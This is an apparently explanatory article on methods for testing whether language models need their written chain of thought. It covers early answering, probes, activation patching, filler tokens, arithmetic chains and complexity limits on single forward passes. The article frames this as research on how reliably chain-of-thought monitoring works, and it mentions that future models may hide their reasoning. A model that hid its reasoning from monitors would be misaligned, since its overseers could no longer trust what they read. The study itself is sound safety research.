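# Which task structures force models to compute answers in their visible reasoning

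## How researchers tell when a model has its answer

Visible reasoning, which research papers call chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer. A model adding up a bill, for example, may write out each addition and then the total. On some tasks the model needs this text to work out its answer, but on others it already has the answer before it starts writing, and the steps that follow are post-hoc reasoning. A reader who sees only the text often cannot tell which has happened.

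Developers care about the difference because they read visible reasoning to check on their models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a model might reason in the open. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to write its thoughts down. They consider the first a more reliable basis for monitoring, since future models may have incentives to hide their reasoning that override a tendency to show it. Researchers use four kinds of test to find out whether a model depends on its visible reasoning, all of which rely on a few facts about how a model produces text.

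### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and keeps 12,288 numbers for every token (Made of Bugs, *Transformers for software engineers*). Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back, so the list is always the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The rest of the layer works on each token separately.

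After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to pick the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes. The numbers the network computes during a pass are called its activations.

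Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps a calculation can have. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass reads the token at the bottom layer and can build on the result. Korbak and colleagues compare visible reasoning to working memory for this reason, and theorists have proved limits on what one pass can compute.

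Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the limit as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run between one readable token and the next. Their upper bound is 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, so the bound is less than three times as high for a model with roughly 27 times as many parameters. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models. It could grow much faster in designs that run the same layers in a loop, or that feed internal numbers back into the network in place of words. Sheffield and colleagues also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including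 GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Direct answers against reasoned answers

The simplest test is to ask a model the same questions twice, once letting it reason and once telling it to give only the answer, and then compare the two accuracies. Researchers judge both against the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions and 1/K on questions with K options (25% with four).

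In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a synthetic puzzle on which guessing scores 17.9%. The model did no better than guessing when it answered directly (17.8%), but scored 51.1% when it reasoned in writing first. The gap between direct and reasoned accuracy can also vary a good deal between tasks for the same model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on a logical deduction task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on a task that involved spotting anachronisms in statements about history.

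Formatting failures can easily distort the comparison. A model may run out of room before it finishes its reasoning, or give a number where the question required an option letter, and a marking program will then count the failure as a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) treats the two accuracies as comparable only if the model gives usable answers at similar rates in both conditions. Dalton (2026) studied addition in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* and kept only the problems on which the model finished in both conditions. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the sums on which the model never stopped writing.

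Average accuracy can also hide the effect of reasoning. If reasoning corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the reasoning changed twenty answers. Researchers have to track individual questions to see these changes.

### Early answering

Early answering tracks a model's answer to a single question over the course of its reasoning. The researcher lets the model write its full reasoning and splits it into steps, usually sentences. They then cut the text after the first step, add a prompt that asks for an immediate answer, and record it. Repeating this after every step gives the answer trajectory. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this kind.

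Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, write the trajectory as A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the direct answer and Aᵢ is the answer after step i. The settling point s is the step at which the last change appears:

s = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₋₁ }, or s = 0 if the answer never changes.

Datta and colleagues index the same change by the step before it, so their number is one lower. The share of the reasoning that comes after the settling point is (Tₙ − Tₛ) / Tₙ, where Tᵢ is the number of tokens written up to step i.

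An invented question shows the arithmetic. A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. A passenger's watch is ten minutes ahead. What time does the watch show on arrival: (A) 16:15, (B) 16:25, (C) 16:35 or (D) 16:45? Suppose the model's direct answer is B, the true arrival time, which ignores the watch. With reasoning, it writes six sentences:

| Step | Sentence | Early answer |
|---|---|---|
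| 1 | The train leaves at 14:50 and needs 95 minutes. | B |
| 2 | 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. | B |
| 3 | So the train arrives at 16:25, and the watch is ahead of that. | C |
| 4 | Ten minutes after 16:25 is 16:35. | C |
| 5 | Counting back 95 minutes from 16:25 gives 14:50, so the arrival time is right. | C |
| 6 | The watch shows 16:35, which is option C. | C |

The last change comes between sentences 2 and 3, so the settling point is 3. Three of the six sentences come after it, which is 50% of the text if the sentences are equally long. The model could answer C before writing 16:35 because, once it had written the arrival time, it could do the remaining addition internally.

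The settling point is sensitive to stray answers. If the model had answered B after sentence 5 and C again after sentence 6, the settling point would move to 6 and the share after it would fall to zero. Datta and colleagues counted about three such brief reversals per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. To filter these out, they accept a new answer only after it has held for k steps in a row. The filter also detects real changes late. With k = 3, the switch to C in the table would count only from sentence 5.

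Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that a model whose reasoning is cut off still runs a few more forward passes before it answers, and can use them to pull together information from the text so far. An early answer therefore shows what the model can produce from that point, but the model may not have formed the answer before the cut.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's answer from its activations, without making the model say anything. Researchers train it on many questions, using the answer the model eventually gave to each one as the target, whether or not that answer was right.

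Cox and colleagues used one of the plainest designs, on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They sorted 500 training questions by the model's final answer, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no").

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For each of 500 new questions, the researchers then measured how closely the activations point along w, with a high score predicting "yes". This pre-reasoning probe uses only activations from before the model starts writing, so if its predictions are accurate, those activations already contain information about the answer.

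Researchers usually score yes-or-no probes by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two "no" questions score 0.6 and 0.1. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not reward a probe for always giving the more common answer. For questions with K options, researchers usually report accuracy and compare it with the 1/K expected from guessing.

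Boppana and colleagues found that probes on single tokens did little better than chance at reading an answer in the middle of a long text, so they used probes that learn which of the tokens so far to give weight to. They ran these on the same stretches of reasoning as early answering and compared the results with those of a second language model that saw only the text. If the probe can predict the answer well before the second model can, the activations contain an answer that the text has not yet revealed. However, Han and colleagues caution that a probe may be detecting the option the model is about to mention rather than one it has settled on.

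### Interventions

Early answering and probes observe. To learn what causes the answer, researchers change something and see whether the answer changes with it.

In a corrupted-step test, researchers change the text of the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, deleted everything after it, and let the original model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The error affected the answer, so the model was not ignoring the written reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the altered sentence or corrected the mistake.

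Steering changes the activations and leaves the text alone. While the model writes, Cox and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α · w.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". The researchers raise the strength in stages and measure how often the answer flips. But a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt the model's reasoning so badly that it guesses, and guessing between two options flips half the answers. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w, and the flip rate for those directions levelled off at around 50%. Only flips beyond that baseline are evidence that w is related to the answer.

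### Needed, readable and used

Papers often conflate three questions: whether the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, whether a researcher can read the answer in the model's activations, and whether the model uses what the researcher can read.

In the watch example, the model answered B directly and C after reasoning, so it needed to write something, though not sentences 4 to 6. A probe at the end of sentence 2 could already read C from the activations while the early answer there is still B. Because the researcher has fitted the probe to hundreds of finished answers, it may combine information that the model itself does not bring together until sentence 3. To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researcher pushes the activations towards D from sentence 2 onwards. If the model still ends on C as often as before, there is no sign that it does. The researcher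 can also change 16:25 in sentence 3 to 16:15. If the model then adds ten minutes and picks B, it is using its written step.

A model can use reasoning that it does not need. Another model might answer C directly and still follow the corrupted sentence to B. Something close to this happened on the anachronism task of Cox and colleagues. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers, while replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more than half in each of the five models.

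A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists among the method's main limitations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this problem in a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into many small features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false output. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing sixteen that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

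In Dalton's addition experiments, probes could read the carries, the 1s that move to the next column, from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Dalton then replaced some of those activations with activations from a matched problem with the opposite carry. Over 64 pairs of problems, the swap never produced the answer that the changed carry implied. This is weaker evidence than a successful swap because, as Dalton says, the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

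A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information it needs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations that represent the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the model's output. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the output, even though probes there recovered little about the count.

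## Chained arithmetic

To find A from the equations A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, a model has to work out B first. A task's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the previous step's result. Arithmetic suits experiments on serial depth because researchers can raise the depth one step at a time by adding equations, and can look for each intermediate number in the model's activations.

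*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used such chains to find out when a model works out each number. The team's revised study, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), reports much lower scores for what a model has worked out before it starts writing.

### Five levels of difficulty

The problems use only addition and subtraction, and every value is a single digit. Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to set out its steps. For A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, which is a Level 3 problem, the model should write:

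If A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, then B = 5, so A = 1 + 5 = 6.

The model copies out the equations, solves for B, puts the result into the equation for A, and adds. The nine models in the 2026 version have between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and nearly all of them solve nearly every problem in this format. The main exception is the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, which gets only 38% right on the longest chains.

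Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 more. Each probe uses the activations at one layer of one token to predict the value of one variable, a digit from 0 to 9. A variable's pre-reasoning score is the accuracy of its best probe across all layers and all tokens in the question. This search covers more than a single probe at the last token before the reasoning would, so a low score means that no probe predicted the value accurately.

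The table gives the 2026 scores for Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning begins. The fourth column shows a value that takes one sum to find, and the last shows the final answer.

| Level | Example | Sums needed | First sum | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | (the answer itself) | A: 35.8% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | A: 49.2% | B: 21.6% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | B: 50.5% | A: 17.9% |
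| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | B: 47.7% | A: 17.2% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | C: 50.6% | A: 18.1% |

Once the model is writing, the score for every value in the last two columns rises above 94%. In the Level 3 example, B becomes readable just before the model writes "B = 5", and A just before it writes "A = 6". All nine models show this pattern.

### What the middling scores mean

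At Level 3, five of the nine models score exactly 17.8% on A before the reasoning, probably because their probes found no useful signal and defaulted to the most common digit in the test problems. If so, the real floor is about 18%, rather than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, and a score of 17.9% for A is not evidence of a trace of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B would then have no readable answer to a two-step or three-step problem when it starts to write, except perhaps for a faint trace at Level 2.

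The 50.5% for B is clearly above the floor but hard to interpret. The model may have added 2 and 3 on some problems and not on others, or it may have narrowed the sum down to two neighbouring digits on every problem. Either could make the probe right about half the time, so the average accuracy doesn't show which happened. The score for B also ranges from 28.9% for Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

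Much of the earlier version's evidence that Qwen2.5-7B solves the first sum while reading the question seems to have come from the probes' training. In that version, the probes read B from the model before the reasoning with 99.7% accuracy, A with 54.7%, and the three-step answer at Level 5 with 25.1%. But there are only 110 ways to add or subtract two single digits and get a single digit, so each can appear many times in 10,000 training problems. A probe can then learn to label "2 + 3" as 5 even if the model has not added anything. In the 2026 version, no sum in the training problems appears in the test problems, and the score for B falls by half.

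Levels 2 and 3 need the same two sums and differ only in the order of the equations. At Level 2, A = 2 + 3 comes first, so the model could compute A before it gets to B = 1 + A. At Level 3, it gets A = 1 + B before it has any information about B. The final answer is only slightly easier to read at Level 2 (21.6%) than at Level 3 (17.9%), which suggests that the order doesn't matter much. At both levels, the answer becomes readable only as the model reaches the end of its written chain.

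Level 4 adds an equation that the model does not need, C = 4 + 5. The earlier version reported that models computed this distractor anyway. In the 2026 version, the probes read C from Qwen2.5-7B with at most 43.7% accuracy, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid computing values it does not need. Their figures only weakly support this. Before the reasoning, the score for C is close to the 47.7% for B, which the model does need, and in Qwen2.5-32B C is slightly easier to read than B (64.4% against 62.8%). The scores for B and C diverge only during the reasoning, when the model writes out B and never mentions C.

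### Swapping one problem's numbers into another

Kudo and colleagues next tested which activations the answer depends on. They took pairs of Level 3 problems with different answers, such as A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3 (answer 6) and A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4 (answer 7). While Qwen2.5-7B worked on the first problem, they replaced its activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from the second problem. They kept the written text fixed, had the model generate only the token being tested, and counted how often the 6 changed to a 7.

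Swapping activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while swapping them in the question had little effect. Each intermediate number depended on the text just before it. In the chain for A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, the researchers could change the 5 in "B = 5" by swapping the activations of "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning, but swapping those of the same equation in the question did almost nothing. They could change the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" by swapping the activations of "B = 5", but not those of "B = 2 + 3". The model evidently reused the 5 it had written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

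Keeping the text fixed prevents a number stored while the model reads the question from changing the answer through the written steps, though it could do so if the model were free to write them. Kudo and colleagues checked this in the earlier version by running the swap under two conditions. The answer changed when the model wrote its own chain after the swap, but stayed the same when they forced the original chain on it. Whatever the model stores while reading the question therefore reaches the answer through the written steps, much as the altered percentage did in the television example.

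Qwen2.5-7B can solve most Level 3 problems without writing the steps, so the results above don't show that it has to write them. Kudo and colleagues also gave the model solved examples with no steps, so that it answered directly. It got 77.8% right, compared with 99.5% when it wrote only "B = 5, A = 6". Probe scores before the output also rose with these examples, from 17.9% to 40.8% for A and from 50.5% to 69.1% for B, so the model had done more of the calculation in advance. A low score before the reasoning can therefore mean that the model postpones work it could do without writing.

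### Longer calculations without written steps

The nine models date from 2024, and newer ones can do much longer calculations without writing anything. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means divide and round down. Working from the inside, −35 × 23 is −805, which becomes −27 after the division and 1,836 after the next multiplication. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and 133 − −1,901 is 2,034. The model can work out 77 − −56 = 133 at any point before the last step, but the other five operations must follow one another, so the serial depth is five.

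When Greenblatt made models answer immediately, GPT-3.5 solved 6.7% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 53.2%.

Greenblatt also assembled 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest. One is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105), which Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly without reasoning. To measure how long a problem can take a person and still be solved by a model without reasoning, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a harder contest for strong high-school students. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the three-to-four-minute problems without reasoning when the prompt repeated the problem five times. When the prompt contained the problem only once, it solved 45.2% of the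 whole set without reasoning. It solved 90.6% when it could reason.

A direct answer may also come from memory. Greenblatt rejected several well-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the problems right without reasoning and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse as the problems get harder, as Opus 4.5 does on the 907 problems Greenblatt used.

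Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar arithmetic test on thirteen models and also tested them on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The table shows eight of the models. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy of a direct answer, and the second is the accuracy when the numbers from 1 to 100 come between the question and the answer.

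| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
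| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |

GPT-5.5 solved almost every arithmetic problem directly, while GPT-5.2 solved fewer than a quarter. Asterisks mark models whose providers do not let outside users write the opening of the model's answer, which Baherwani and colleagues normally do to stop a model from including reasoning. They warn that selection effects may distort the marked scores. If the scores are accurate, GPT-5.5 no longer needs to write out its reasoning for calculations of five to seven operations, which most of the other models usually get wrong without writing.

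Qwen3.5-397B gets 99.3% of the multiplications right and 18.9% of the nested problems. Kimi K2.5 shows nearly as wide a gap. Serial depth may explain part of the gap. In long multiplication, the digit products don't depend on one another, so a model can compute many of them in parallel before adding them up. In nested arithmetic, each step needs the result of the one before. The models may also have trained more on multiplication, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

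### Filler tokens and repeated problems

The numbers from 1 to 100 in this test are filler tokens, text that is the same for every question and contains nothing about the problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. Claude 3 Opus was the first model in which Greenblatt could measure a gain from filler.

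In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the arithmetic problems from 46.8% to 58.7%, and repeating the problem ten times raised it to 59.8%. Dots and "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well as counting on the competition problems. For other models, repetition was more reliable than counting. Repetition raised GPT-5.2's score from 25.0% to 33.3%, while counting barely changed it. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repetition but dropped to 31.8% with counting. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lets the models that benefit from it solve problems about 1.3 times as long.

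Filler gives a model more computation, but it does not let the model take more steps in a row. Let h(ℓ, t) stand for the activations of token t after layer ℓ. They depend only on the layer below, at the same token and the tokens before it:

h(ℓ, t) = F( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) ).

In a model with L layers, any route from the question to the answer has L steps, however many filler tokens lie along the way. But if the model writes m intermediate results, a calculation can run through up to (m + 1) × L layers. A 60-layer model that writes four intermediate results has up to 300 layers available. With four dots instead, it still has 60. Filler therefore doesn't change the opaque serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues measure, when that depth is counted in layers.

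Filler adds width, since it gives each layer more tokens at which to compute. In Greenblatt's example, the model could work out 77 − −56 at one token and −35 × 23 at another. It could also split a multiplication into parts, or do the same calculation at several tokens and combine the results. But it cannot multiply −27 by −68 until it has found −27, no matter how many filler dots come first.

Repeating the problem also adds width, and it may help when the equations are out of order. In A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, the model first processes the equation for A without having seen the one for B. When it processes the equation for A again in the second copy, B = 2 + 3 is already among the earlier tokens. Repetition doesn't add layers, so the model still needs the same number of steps, but more tokens have access to all the information they need.

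### What happens at the filler tokens

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 while the models used filler. One task closely resembles the chains of Kudo and colleagues. Given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other equations, the model has to find 3da − 79, which requires computing 102, then 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Both models also improved on sums built from looked-up facts.

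Brauer and colleagues tracked the calculation with the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-picking step to activations from an earlier layer to show which number they are closest to producing. They tested DeepSeek V3 with no filler, with 25 filler dots and with written reasoning, using 500 problems per condition. Without filler, the model worked through the whole chain at the token where it had to answer, with the early numbers in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the numbers appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler tokens. With written reasoning, each number appeared just before the model wrote it down.

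The filler therefore looks like an ordinary single pass spread over more tokens, as expected from the layer argument. Brauer and colleagues base the comparison on a visual summary of one task and do not claim to show that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

It also helps to explain how filler can double accuracy on a serial task. DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the problems without filler, so it has enough layers for a chain of this length at least some of the time. Filler seems to make it more reliable at a calculation its layers can already complete. If so, filler should not help on a chain too long for the layers. This may be one reason Qwen3.5-397B gains nothing from filler on nested arithmetic, though counting barely helps that model on multiplication either.

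Brauer and colleagues then checked whether the model uses what it computes at the filler tokens. They took 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different number in the middle of the chain. In each pair, they took the information that later tokens read from the first problem's filler tokens and copied it into the second problem. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the tokens the model might produce. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs but switched to the first problem's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changes just spoiled the calculation. The filler tokens do affect the answer, but the model also draws on the question itself.

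Some of the benefit of filler may not come from extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, so the tokens could not contain anything computed from the question. Filler still improved accuracy on multiplication problems without solved examples. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model spreads its attention or keeps track of position. Filler can also hurt accuracy by disrupting the answer format. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

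In Brauer and colleagues' tasks, filler tokens helped only when they came after the question. This is consistent with the model using them to work on the problem, since tokens placed before the question cannot attend to it. But improved accuracy with filler does not by itself show that a model has carried out hidden steps.

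## Parity, graph cycles and subsequence sums

The equation chains above need at most five or six steps in a row, and some newer models can finish them without writing out the steps. Researchers can make the parity, cycle and subsequence-sum tasks as long as they like. In the parity task, the model has to say whether a chosen digit appears an odd or even number of times in a string. In the cycle task, it gets a list of the arrows in a graph and has to say whether they lead from one given point to another. In the subsequence-sum task, it has to find the largest total it can make from a list without using two neighbouring numbers. For the list 2, 4, 6, 6, the largest total is 10, from the second and fourth numbers.

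The obvious way to do each task is to go through the input one item at a time. This takes more steps as the input grows, but the model's number of layers stays the same. Some tasks that take many steps this way also have fast parallel solutions, so theorists have tried to work out which tasks a single forward pass can do.

### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists compare a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that combine inputs of 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. TC⁰ is a larger class that also allows majority gates, which let a circuit count by outputting 1 when more than half of their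 inputs are 1.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it stores each number with a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC⁰. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly every known result for transformers without written reasoning puts them inside TC⁰.

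Such a limit rules out a task only if the task lies outside the class, and for TC⁰ this is usually a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, note that these transformers cannot decide whether a path leads from one point to another in an arbitrary directed graph unless TC⁰ equals NL, which theorists believe, but have not proved, is a larger class. The cycle task is a special case in which only one arrow leaves each point, but theorists expect it to lie outside TC⁰ too.

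Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds on the depth of a pass, which increase only slightly with input length. For Gemma 3 1B and a text of T tokens, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂T operations, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations.

### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also proved that writing intermediate steps removes the limit. In their construction, the model evaluates a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. To work out "b and not a", it first writes the value of "not a", then reads that value along with b and writes the result. Each pass evaluates only one gate, whose inputs are already in the text. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, however deep the circuit is. The proof allows a different set of parameters for each input length.

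Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of written steps matters when the input has n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (an amount that grows with log n) |
| About n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including parity |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms |

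The results in the last two rows assume idealised attention and a slightly more flexible version of the normalisation that real models use. A number of steps that grows with n² is enough to solve directed graph connectivity, but if the usual conjectures hold, about log n steps are not.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to work out the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. This problem lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as theorists believe. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Training on written steps also gives a model more examples to learn from, so the researchers trained another set of models to predict the intermediate results without writing them down and reading them back. Only the models that wrote their steps solved the task well.

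These theorems concern getting every input right, so a model could fail by their standard while answering almost every question correctly. He, Fan and colleagues therefore studied average accuracy in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). They defined a task's "ceiling" as the best average score that circuits of a fixed depth can reach as the inputs grow. They proved that replacing a model's reasoning with anything that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, such as filler tokens, brings the score down to the ceiling or below.

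One task is to combine a sequence of rotations, which has 60 possible results. Its ceiling is 1.7%, the accuracy expected from guessing, again assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Small transformers trained on this task scored 100% with written steps, and between 1.5% and 1.9% when the researchers replaced those steps. He and colleagues then gave Qwen3 models the problem in words. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations and 29% on eight, but no model scored above 3% without reasoning. However, the models did just as badly without reasoning on two similar tasks with a ceiling of 100%, so the ceiling alone can't explain their failure on the rotation task.

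The results also depend on the architecture. DiffusionGemma revises a whole stretch of text over many steps, whereas a standard model writes one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the intermediate drafts, and at up to 1.1 times if they can.

### How long the input has to be

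A theorem about inputs of unlimited length may have little bearing on a string of 50 digits. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large an input a transformer can handle with a given number of layers. With 32 layers, it can decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 points, and with 80 layers, in graphs of up to 2.1 billion. Every two extra layers double the maximum graph size.

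Layers can go so far because a parallel method can double its reach each round. In the first round, the method finds where the arrow from each point in a graph leads. The second round reaches two arrows ahead of each point, the third four, and the fourth eight. A walk of 64 arrows thus needs about seven rounds.

For tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as parity, 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols. He et al. found a similar pattern in their small models. Without written steps, models with two layers tracked about the first 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

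The best-known experiment on parity and cycles in full-size language models uses strings of at most 100 digits and graphs of at most 100 arrows. One of its two models, Qwen3-32B, has 64 layers. In theory, that is more than enough for both tasks at these sizes, so limited depth does not explain why the model fails them when it answers directly. Suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

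### Solutions that training misses

A shallow circuit can compute parity. For the string 1011, it can check in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. Only the last check fails, so the string has three 1s, an odd number. These checks need counting gates, so parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for strings of every length, and that two layers are enough. The two-layer designs rely on features that real models lack, but the paper also gives a four-layer design without most of them. Even so, transformers trained on parity without written steps consistently fail to learn it on long strings.

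The difficulty seems to come from how much the answer depends on each digit. A task's sensitivity at a given input is the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own. In parity, flipping any one digit changes the answer, so a string of 100 digits has a sensitivity of 100. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer can represent such a task only with parameters set so precisely that a small change ruins the result. Longer strings require even more precision. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s also requires counting, but does not have this problem.

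In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) add that functions like parity take up a vanishingly small part of the parameter space, so a random starting point almost certainly misses them. Their proof also covers a function that just returns the first bit, so the result may be more relevant to extremely long inputs than to strings of 100 digits.

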